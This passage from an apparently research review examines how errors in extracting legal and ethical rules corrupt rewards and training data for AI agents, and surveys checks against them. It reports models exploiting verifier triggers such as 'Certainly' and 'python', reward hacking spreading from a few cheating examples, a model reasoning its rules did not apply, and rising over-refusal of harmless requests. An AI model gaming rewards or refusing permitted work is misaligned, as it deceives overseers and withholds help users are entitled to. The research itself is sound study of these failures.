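Some results suggest that a model can learn well despite many wrong labels. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the two error rates separately on programming tasks. The model's best average score was 0.892 with 5% errors in each direction, 0.869 with 30%, and 0.781 with 50%, where *J* is zero. These figures come from a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

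Errors that arise naturally can be harmless too. Programming tests often accept wrong programs because they don't cover every case. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with such tests, and the wrong programs that passed did not become more common. On average, the tests still separated correct programs from wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the leaky tests inflated rewards during training but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

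Tolerance for wrong labels has limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although *J* was still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed training length, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Errors from language models acting as verifiers also seem to do more harm than the theory of random errors predicts. In one comparison, judge models that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Extractors often score below 81% on the legal fields that require judgment, though the two kinds of accuracy aren't directly comparable.

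The evidence for tolerance is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21 points on the same mathematics test with completely random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, and some suspect that the test questions were in its pretraining data. Models from other families improved little or got worse with random rewards. Some of the apparent tolerance may therefore come from Qwen's pretraining.

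### Errors that a model can learn to use

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this most clearly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately built faults into the verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | What happened |
|---|---|
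| Rejects some correct answers at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower learning; one model switched to Chinese |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Learning stalled |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Learning stalled |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The two words led to different accuracies because a model that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, while a model that mentioned "python" tended to write something that looked like computer code and then make up its output.

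Egashira and colleagues measured the "conditional advantage" of a trigger, which is how much higher or lower the correct verifier scores answers containing it than other answers to the same question. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually made learning stall at a lower level if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

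In another variation, Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or too low so that it accepted errors in only one direction. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models ended up worse, especially the larger one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

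The verifier that rejected English is the closest match to the invented numbers above. It penalized correct answers for being in English, and the models learned to avoid English. Egashira and colleagues classify the result as a delay, because a correct sum in Chinese is still correct, though someone who wanted answers in English would have been less satisfied. In law the harm could be greater, because the agent may learn to avoid exactly the conduct that the situation requires.

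Extracted rules can also have the opposite fault and allow conduct they should prohibit. In the earlier EU AI Act example, merging two duties risked leaving a rule that a company could satisfy by keeping perfect records of a wrong conclusion. If a judge model applied that rule, an agent could earn its reward by writing good records, even if its conclusion was wrong. Gupta and Joshi consider this kind of error the most dangerous because the agent can trigger it at will.

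In an intermediate case, researchers replaced correct mathematics answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy fell gradually, without a collapse. It dropped by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. An extractor and an agent built on similar models might similarly share misreadings.

### Wrong criteria and missing criteria

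A rubric is a judge model's list of written criteria. An extractor that turns a code of conduct into rules is in effect writing a rubric, so errors in rubrics are more relevant here than errors in arithmetic.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers damaged rubrics in two ways. Reversing the criteria lowered the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some of them out lowered it much less. For legal texts, this suggests that turning a permission into a ban could do more harm than losing a rule. A lost exception is harder to classify because it is an omission, but the remaining rule gives the opposite answer in the cases the exception covers.

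A better judge doesn't necessarily help. In a study of medical rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without seeing the rubric, on 78% of prompts they preferred the model from before training. The strong judge had applied the rubric accurately, but the rubric did not describe a good answer. A judge model that accurately applied a badly extracted rule would have the same problem.

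### How a judge model fills gaps

Even correctly extracted principles may use vague words or conflict with one another, and the judge model has to settle these points before it can give a verdict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the verdicts depend on which model is judging.

The study started from three collections of human preferences. Each item has two AI answers to the same request and a record of which one was preferred. A language model read a sample of the items and proposed principles that might explain the choices, much as an extractor infers a norm from a verdict. A model then applied each principle to new pairs and recorded whether the principle was relevant and, if so, which answer it favoured. The study used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1.

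| Question about a principle | Same model, asked twice | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to this pair? | 87% agreement | 83% agreement |
| Which answer does it favour? | 81% agreement | 72% agreement |

Models reading identical text gave the same answer to the second question only 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model, since even the same model gave matching answers only 81% of the time. Changing the model added about eight percentage points of disagreement. Rewriting the principles to make them clearer barely changed the agreement rate.

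Clifford and colleagues also tested two ways of combining the principles. In one, a language model received the whole list and chose the better answer. In the other, a program chose the answer that more principles favoured. The two methods agreed on 73% of pairs. The language model matched the human choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the program.

The researchers take this small advantage as a warning. A model that reads a list of principles can give some more weight than others and add considerations that nobody wrote down. This may improve its verdicts, but it also makes them depend partly on the model's own preferences. With the clearer principles, agreement between the two methods rose to 78% and the language model's advantage shrank to about one point, so better drafting leaves less for the model to fill in. Clifford and colleagues did not train any model on the verdicts.

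A company's real specification produced similar disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and being honest about costs. The answers from twelve models diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases. The researchers then asked separate copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's model specification, which each judge received in full.

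Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, with an overall kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%. If these verdicts were used as rewards, an agent trained on Claude's verdicts would receive about a third more penalties than one trained on o3's, even though both judges applied the same specification.

In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applicants, and the model gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude judged the answer compliant because it revealed nothing confidential, while the o3 judge found a violation because it gave financial advice without a disclaimer. The researchers checked such cases and found few outright mistakes. They attribute most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the specification. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the judges would presumably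 agree more often on ordinary ones.

The judge's freedom in applying extracted rules could help or hurt. If an extractor omits the exception for reporting child abuse, a judge model that knows French law might apply the exception anyway. A developer would then see sensible verdicts and conclude that the rule was sound. The missing exception might affect verdicts only after a different model replaced the judge.

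A model can also learn the wrong lesson from verdicts recorded without reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the second, which is more detailed. A model might infer that people want detail, but the annotator's reason was that the first reply sounded dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Nay's records of court opinions likewise had a field for the verdict but none for the court's reasons.

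### Stories written from a constitution

Instead of using labels, some developers now have a model write thousands of stories and conversations in which an AI system follows a set of principles. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes such a pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline starts from the 2026 version of Claude's constitution and uses a single model, Claude Opus 5, for nearly every step.

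Opus 5 first extracts principles from individual sections of the constitution. It then invents situations that test each principle, such as one where a user could reach a reasonable goal more easily by getting around some form of oversight. It uses these situations to write conversations in which an assistant gives advice, and stories about AI characters. A fresh copy of the model rewrites each draft using either the relevant section or the whole constitution, and another call to the model scores the result. The collection has about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens (word fragments).

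One sentence in the extraction prompt determines much of the content. It describes the behaviour that the documents should counteract: an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". The extracted principles therefore concentrate on oversight, honesty and self-interest. This focus is reasonable for a safety project, but the collection doesn't represent the whole constitution evenly, and a different sentence would have produced different principles from the same text.

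Opus 5's scores are the main check on fidelity. An advice conversation needed at least 9 out of 10 for alignment with the constitution and 8 for realism, and a story needed at least 8 on both of its scales. Lowet and Kurzeja set these thresholds after reading a pilot sample, and they also reviewed random samples of the finished documents. They do not report how often people found that a document misrepresented the constitution. Since Opus 5 also wrote the documents, it may overlook its own misreadings when scoring them.

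Filtering removed about half of the planned advice conversations, partly because Opus 5 refused to draft around 10% of the prompts. The refused situations were probably among the more extreme ones, so the collection may have the least coverage of the cases where guidance matters most.

Lowet and Kurzeja used the collection to train adapters, small sets of extra numbers that change a model's behaviour while leaving the model itself unchanged. They also trained adapters on a control collection, which the same pipeline produced from an invented handbook that covered careful work and had no ethical content. They subtracted the control adapter from the constitutional one to remove effects that came only from the style of the documents.

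In the main tests, on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the constitutional documents raised the model's rate of resisting multi-turn manipulation by about 15 percentage points. After subtraction, the gain was about 30 points. In simulated office tasks, the model almost stopped leaking embarrassing information to get its way. The training included no harmful requests, so the model had evidently learned something more general than a list of things to refuse.

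After subtraction, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and the model became somewhat worse at programming and using software tools. The study did not compare faithful documents with unfaithful ones, so it cannot show whether the extra refusals come from the constitution or from the way Opus 5 presented it.

The control documents also changed the model. They were stories about careful work with no moral content, but training on them made the model easier to manipulate and less likely to refuse harmless requests. A developer who trains an agent on text derived from a code of conduct therefore can't assume that the code caused every change in the agent's behaviour.

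### What the writing model passes on

A model's habits show up in the training data it writes. In the constitutional collection, a third of the system prompts (instructions given to the AI before a conversation) began with "Deployment context:". Lowet and Kurzeja reduced this and similar stock phrases to less than 1% of the documents, which was possible because a program can count a fixed phrase. A habitual way of interpreting a principle would be much harder to find because its wording varies.

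A model trained on another model's output can also pick up its bad habits. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained six models on worked solutions written by another model. Only 1.2% of the solutions contained reward hacking, which means cheating to get the reward instead of doing the task. During reinforcement learning afterward, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models also learned to cheat without seeing any such solutions, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

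These numbers are too small to show that the examples made cheating more common. The difference in severity is more striking and suggests that a few bad examples can prepare a model for behaviour that later rewards strengthen. The study looked at cheating on a programming task, so it does not show that an agent would learn an extractor's reading of the law in the same way.

### The untested link to conduct

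No published experiment appears to have put known extraction errors into training data from legal or ethical texts and then measured how the trained agent behaved. The claim that such errors change an agent's behavior is therefore an inference from measured extraction errors and from the measured effects of faulty rewards in other fields.

The effect may be weaker than the invented numbers suggest. Large models learn a good deal of law in pretraining, including the difference between an allegation and a finding. If what a model learned then contradicts the labels, further training may have to overcome it, and a developer may stop training before that happens. A model's existing tendencies also affected whether it learned to exploit a faulty verifier in arithmetic.

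Principles a model has already learned may not protect it much from wrong labels. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained a model to follow a constitution that included rules against causing harm and cheating on tests, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. The earlier training slowed one form of rule-breaking but prevented neither. For nearly all its harmful answers, the model had reasoned that its rules did not apply. The rewards were deliberately and consistently wrong, which is harsher than an extractor's scattered mistakes. The difference would be smaller for lawful conduct that the extractor labels bad 80% of the time.

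Ordinary tests might not reveal the effect. Bell and colleagues derived two constitutions, one from preferences alone and one that also drew on people's stated reasons and values, and trained a model on each. The two models performed about equally well on standard benchmarks, but the second emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination much more in its answers. Similarly, an agent that had learned to avoid accusations could do well on a general test of legal knowledge. To detect the problem, a researcher would have to ask it about conduct that is lawful but likely to provoke a complaint.

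## How extraction can be checked and corrected

Testing a trained agent can reveal the effect of wrong labels, but only after training is complete. Most remedies are applied earlier, to the records. A developer can start by giving the extractor clearer instructions, which raised accuracy considerably in the Slovak drink-driving study. The developer can then check the extractor's output in several ways, though each misses some errors.

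### Tying each field to its source

The simplest check is to require a source passage for every field and have ordinary software look for that passage in the document. Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Are the Facts?* when they extracted descriptions of crimes from Slovak judgments. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 copied out each description, a program found the matching passage in the judgment, and the dataset kept the court's words instead of the model's copy. An invented passage would have had no match. In a sample of 100 copies, only 26 were perfect, but 97 were at least 95% identical to the source and none fell below 80%.

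Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, built a similar filter for Italian tax judgments. DeepSeek V3 listed the statutes, precedents and legal principles behind each decision, and software checked whether each one appeared in the judgment. Of 264 references from 50 judgments, 31 were false. The filter removed 29 of the false references and 7 valid ones, reducing the share of false references from 11.7% to 0.9%. The two false references it missed combined a number and year from the judgment with the wrong court.

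This kind of filter can't find what the extractor left out. DeepSeek found only 70% to 82% of the legal issues that the experts found, partly because its instructions asked for one or two main issues. The filter also doesn't test whether the extractor interpreted a reference correctly. The experts rejected about one in five of the model's explanations of why the judge had cited a source.

A record can therefore be false even when its quotation is real. In the M&T Bank case, a program would probably have found the phrase "expensive, poor-performing" in the opinion and passed the record, even though the description came from the plaintiffs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports the same pattern in scientific papers written by AI agents. Of 53 claims that the agents' files did not support, 47 used a number that was in the files but meant something else, such as a standard deviation reported as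 a mean. The other 6 used a number that the researchers could not find.

A quotation may also support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, as judged by a language model. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of Opus 5's remaining claims were partially supported, and searching the same guidelines for better quotations raised its fully supported share to 85.1%, so much of the gap came from badly chosen quotations rather than false claims. An extractor would make the same mistake if it quoted the ban in Rule 1.6 without the exceptions that follow.

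Software should match quotations to their sources because language models can miss mismatches. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took a legal citation with a quotation from page 364 of a court report and changed the page number to 371. Page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City and doesn't contain the quoted words, but GPT-5 still accepted the citation.

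### Translating rules back into prose

Back-translation checks meaning. Someone turns the extracted rule back into an ordinary sentence and compares it with the source. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, tested this in November 2026. Access-control policies determine who may use which data, as in "doctors may read patient records". The researchers took 714 such sentences from public requirements documents and processed them in four steps:

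1. The extractor, Qwen3.8-27B, filled in a form with the person, the action, the data, any condition, and whether the action was permitted, required or forbidden.
2. Software turned each rule into an English sentence, using a fixed template.
3. In a separate call, a model compared this sentence with the source sentence and judged whether the source stated the rule. It also received the two preceding sentences, to resolve words such as "he".
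4. If the model found a mismatch, a person reviewed the rule.

The fixed template is a sensible precaution, because a model that wrote the sentence freely could hide the mistake that the check should expose.

To measure detection, Habib and colleagues planted 650 errors in existing sets of rules.

| Planted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission turned into prohibition, or the reverse | 120 | 100% |
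| Wrong response in an obligation | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong data | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong person | 120 | 95.0% |
| Data too broad, such as the whole patient record | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |

The check found 94.6% of the errors overall. An earlier program, which tested only whether the rules were well formed, had found 9.2% of the cases where the data were too broad. The new check's false alarm rate on unaltered rules was 2.3% for permissions (of 610), 9% for prohibitions (2 of 23) and 26% for obligations (15 of 58), though Habib and colleagues think many of the flagged obligations really were wrong.

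The planted errors were fairly easy to spot, because most of the wrong names shared no word with the originals and appeared nowhere in the source sentence. None of them turned a permission into a duty, so the 100% in the first row does not cover errors like the one in the accountant example, where "may" became "must".

The extractor's own mistakes were a harder test. Its output was wrong for 31 of the 714 sentences. The system sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person, including 26 of the 31 with errors. In 17 of those 26, the extractor had recorded only that one thing was part of another, with no permission or duty. Back-translation had no rule to translate in these cases, and simple keyword checks caught most of them.

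The system's main weakness was in catching lost conditions. It missed three of the four sentences in which the extractor had dropped one. This is worrying for legal texts, where extraction often drops conditions and exceptions. For example, a model could easily accept "A lawyer shall not reveal client information" as a faithful version of Rule 1.6 because it agrees with the rule's first words. A developer could also ask the model whether the source contains a condition or exception that the sentence omits. That check would still fail if the model did not receive the part of the source containing the exception. The French ban on revealing secrets, for example, would pass because its exceptions are in the next article.

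Qwen3.8-27B was both extractor and judge, so it could have missed its own errors. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the system found 24 of the 31 errors. Using both judges left four errors undetected, compared with five for Qwen alone, so the second model added little.

Habib and colleagues did not test court opinions. For an opinion, the back-translated sentence would need to identify who was speaking. "M&T Bank failed to monitor the investments" might match a sentence in the opinion's background section, whereas "The court found that M&T Bank failed to monitor the investments" would require the judge model to look for a finding.

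### Sending experts the cases that divide models

Experts can't read everything, so a developer may have several models label the same material and send people only the cases on which they disagree. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks by tutors, choosing among 30 labels. The researchers measured disagreement about each remark as

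*D* = −Σ *p*c log₂ *p*c / log₂ *n*

Here *p*c is the share of models that assigned label *c*, and *n* is the number of models. *D* is 0 when all the models assign the same label and 1 when each assigns a different one. If six models are split evenly between two labels, *D* is about 0.39.

Two experts then each labelled 60 of the disputed remarks and explained their choices, without seeing the models' answers. Another model used these explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. On 4,032 other remarks, the six models' accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. The models reached only 57.8% with instructions that the experts had themselves revised over six months.

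Each expert spent about three hours on the disputed remarks, compared with an estimated 300 hours on the longer project. This comparison makes the shorter method look better than it is, because the experts used what they had learned in the 300 hours. The type of work also mattered. When the experts instead reviewed changes that a model had proposed to the instructions, accuracy ended up between 52.0% and 53.7%, so approving drafts helped very little.

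This method cannot detect mistakes that all the models make, and models share biases. On the ten labels with the least disagreement, the models' F1 was only 0.66 with the original instructions and 0.73 with the best revision. If six models all mistook the M&T allegations for findings, *D* would be 0 and no expert would see the records. A developer can guard against this by also giving the experts some randomly chosen records. If 15% of the records in a collection contain the same error, a random sample of 200 will include about 30 examples of it.

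### Correcting the total

A random sample also makes it possible to correct a statistic for the extractor's bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this by subtracting the average error in the sample from the model's overall result:

corrected share = (1/*N*) Σ *f* − (1/*n*) Σ (*f* − *y*)

The first sum covers all *N* records and the second covers the *n* records that experts have labelled. For each record, *f* is the model's label and *y* is the expert's, with 1 for "negative" and 0 for anything else.

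Suppose a model labels 60% of 3,500 court records negative. Experts label a random sample of 200 of these records, and the model's share of negatives in that sample is 15 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 45%.

The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 √(σ²₍f−y₎/*n* + σ²₍f₎/*N*)

where the two variances measure how much the model's errors and its labels vary. If every error in the sample is a false negative verdict, the margin is about 5 points. The experts' 200 labels alone would give about 7, so the model's labels help even though they are biased. But suppose the model wrongly labels 25% of the records negative and misses another 10% that are negative. The bias is still 15 points, but the margin grows to about 8, and the developer would do better to ignore the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting how much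 weight the model's labels get according to their quality.

Design-based supervised learning works similarly but doesn't require every record to have the same chance of being checked. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

*ỹ* = *g* + (*R*/*π*)(*y* − *g*)

In the simplest version, *g* is the model's label, *R* is 1 if an expert checked the record and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the known probability that an expert would check it. Because *π* is known, a developer could check more of the disputed records, or more rulings on motions to dismiss, and still get an unbiased total. The method fails if some records have no chance of being checked, as when experts see only the cases on which the models disagree.

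In the example, *π* is 200/3,500, so each correction counts 17.5 times. If the model labelled a record negative and the expert disagreed, the new value is 1 + 17.5 × (0 − 1) = −16.5. Thirty such records reduce the number of negatives from 2,100 to 1,575, which is 45% of 3,500.

The total is now right on average, but a value of −16.5 cannot be used to judge anyone's conduct. The experts have identified 30 of an estimated 525 false negatives, and the other 495 or so are still in the collection. An agent trained on the records learns from each label separately, so correcting the total does not help it. Reducing every penalty to compensate would also weaken the penalties for real breaches. Egami and colleagues state that their method is not meant for classifying individual documents.

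The correction works well for statistics. On one misinformation dataset, labels from a model with 77.6% accuracy gave an estimate of the share of misinformation that was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, analyses that used uncorrected model labels had a 30–38% risk of finding an effect that did not exist, when the intended risk was 5%. Correction reduced the risk, but when 1,000 expert labels were available, using those alone gave the best balance between false discoveries and missed ones. According to *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), researchers have no formula for deciding when correction is better than collecting more expert labels.

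Both methods also assume that the experts' labels are correct. When competent lawyers disagree, the corrected total depends on which lawyers labelled the sample.

These methods mainly help developers find where errors come from. For example, estimating error rates for each procedural stage could show that nearly all the false negatives come from rulings on motions to dismiss. The developer could then extract those rulings again or leave them out.

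### Training from the policy itself

If conversion causes the errors, a developer might try to skip it. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave without a policy in its prompt as it would with the policy there. The method uses two copies of the same model, a teacher that has the policy in its prompt and a student that doesn't.

1. A strong model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and writes requests that would lead an assistant to violate it.
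2. The teacher and the student both answer each request. The researchers compute how much more probable the student finds its own answer than the teacher's, and keep the requests with the largest difference. These are the ones where the policy changes the model's behaviour most.
3. The student answers the selected requests again. At each word or word fragment, the training program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every likely continuation.
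4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference, and the teacher slowly follows the student's changes.

The quantity that training reduces is

Σₜ KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With the student's probabilities first, it heavily penalises the student for favouring continuations to which the teacher assigns very low probability. No one has to write example answers or assign rewards.

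The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B with a general safety policy. The middle column is the average over four tests.

| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning on written examples | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |

PolicyAlign was only slightly safer than fine-tuning on examples, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. With a legal policy, it reduced the average harmfulness of answers on one test from 3.94 to 2.08 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the model still answered 98.5% of harmless legal requests. It also improved results in tests with medical and financial policies. A language model scored the results in all three fields.

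The method has an advantage in handling exceptions because the teacher has the whole policy in its context whenever it responds, and models apply nested exceptions much better than they write them down. But the strongest evidence for this difference comes from the leading models of 2026, and the main PolicyAlign experiments used older models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Misreadings may move into the teacher instead of disappearing. If the teacher treats "may" as "must", the student learns to do the same, and there is no extracted rule for a lawyer to inspect. The selection step could make this worse, because a misreading can change the teacher's behaviour as much as a correct reading can, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The training requests also all invite violations, so they give the student little practice in using permissions, such as a lawyer's freedom to warn people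 about poisoned water.

PolicyAlign also involves some conversion. According to an appendix, the researchers "lightly" rewrote the source documents as instructions for the model. They based the legal policy on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which include Rule 1.6. Wu and colleagues state that the new versions preserve the core requirements, but they don't report checking the exceptions. Their tests measured harmfulness, not whether the model had learned the lawyers' rules correctly. They also acknowledge that the method needs a clear policy, while real policies can be long and ambiguous. A court opinion would be even harder to use, because someone would first have to work out which rule it supports.

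### What the remedies cost

Computing is cheap in all of these methods, and expert time is not.

| Method | Computing | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction with source matching | About $0.50 per 1,000 judgments for Bendová and colleagues, $3.50 for Piccioli and colleagues | None for routine matching |
| Back-translation | 3 minutes for 1,148 rules on a server with two consumer graphics cards | Review of 75 out of 714 sentences |
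| Review guided by disagreement | Six models label every item | About 3 hours for each of two experts |
| Statistical correction | Negligible | 50 hours for 200 records, at 15 minutes each |
| PolicyAlign | 10 to 16 hours on one data-centre graphics processor | Not reported |

The rates for judgments are based on fairly short documents, and long American opinions would cost more. Even so, human review soon takes up most of the budget. If a check flagged 10.5% of a million opinions and a lawyer spent fifteen minutes on each, the review would take about 13 years of full-time work. A developer who can't afford that could review the most serious discrepancies first, using a severity-weighted score like the one for precedents.

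### A minimum record

All the checks on records work better if the record has fields for the information that extractors tend to lose. Besides the person, the action and the verdict, a record of a norm should contain at least the source passage, the speaker, the procedural stage, the normative force and any exceptions. "Undecided" should be a permitted value. The table shows how this would work for a claim in the M&T case and for a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

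| Field | M&T: expensive share classes | Rule 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The committee | A lawyer |
| Action | Choosing costlier shares | Revealing client information |
| Source passage | The passage on share classes, and the sentence that identifies the source of the facts | Paragraphs (a) and (b) in full |
| Speaker | The plaintiffs | The American Bar Association |
| Procedural stage | Motion to dismiss | Not applicable |
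| Normative force | Required: prudent investment | Forbidden |
| Exceptions | None stated | Consent, implied permission and seven purposes; all permit disclosure, none requires it |
| Verdict | Undecided | Not applicable |

The extra fields let software find contradictions. A record needs review if the speaker is a plaintiff, the stage is a motion to dismiss and the verdict is "negative". This test would have flagged all five negative M&T records if the extractor had filled in the speaker and stage correctly. It plausibly would have done so for at least three of them, since it had already written "Plaintiffs allege" in another field.

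Some evidence suggests that a fuller form also improves extraction. In the access-control study, the form had fields for normative force and conditions, and 95.7% of the results were faithful to the source sentences. When the same model wrote rules directly, at most 90.3% were. Forcing the output into a valid format alone did not make it more accurate. But Piccioli and colleagues warn that a rigid form can lead a model to invent content for fields the source does not address, and that even experts give inconsistent answers when a form is complicated. An extractor should therefore be allowed to leave a field empty.

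"Undecided" should mean only that the court left the question open. If the extractor can't determine what the court decided, it should mark the record for review. This avoids the problem with Nay's "unsure" label, which covered both situations.

It is also safer to leave undecided records out of the rewards and use them to test whether the agent can recognise that a court has not ruled. Even a reward of zero would teach the agent to avoid undecided conduct if lawful conduct earns +1.
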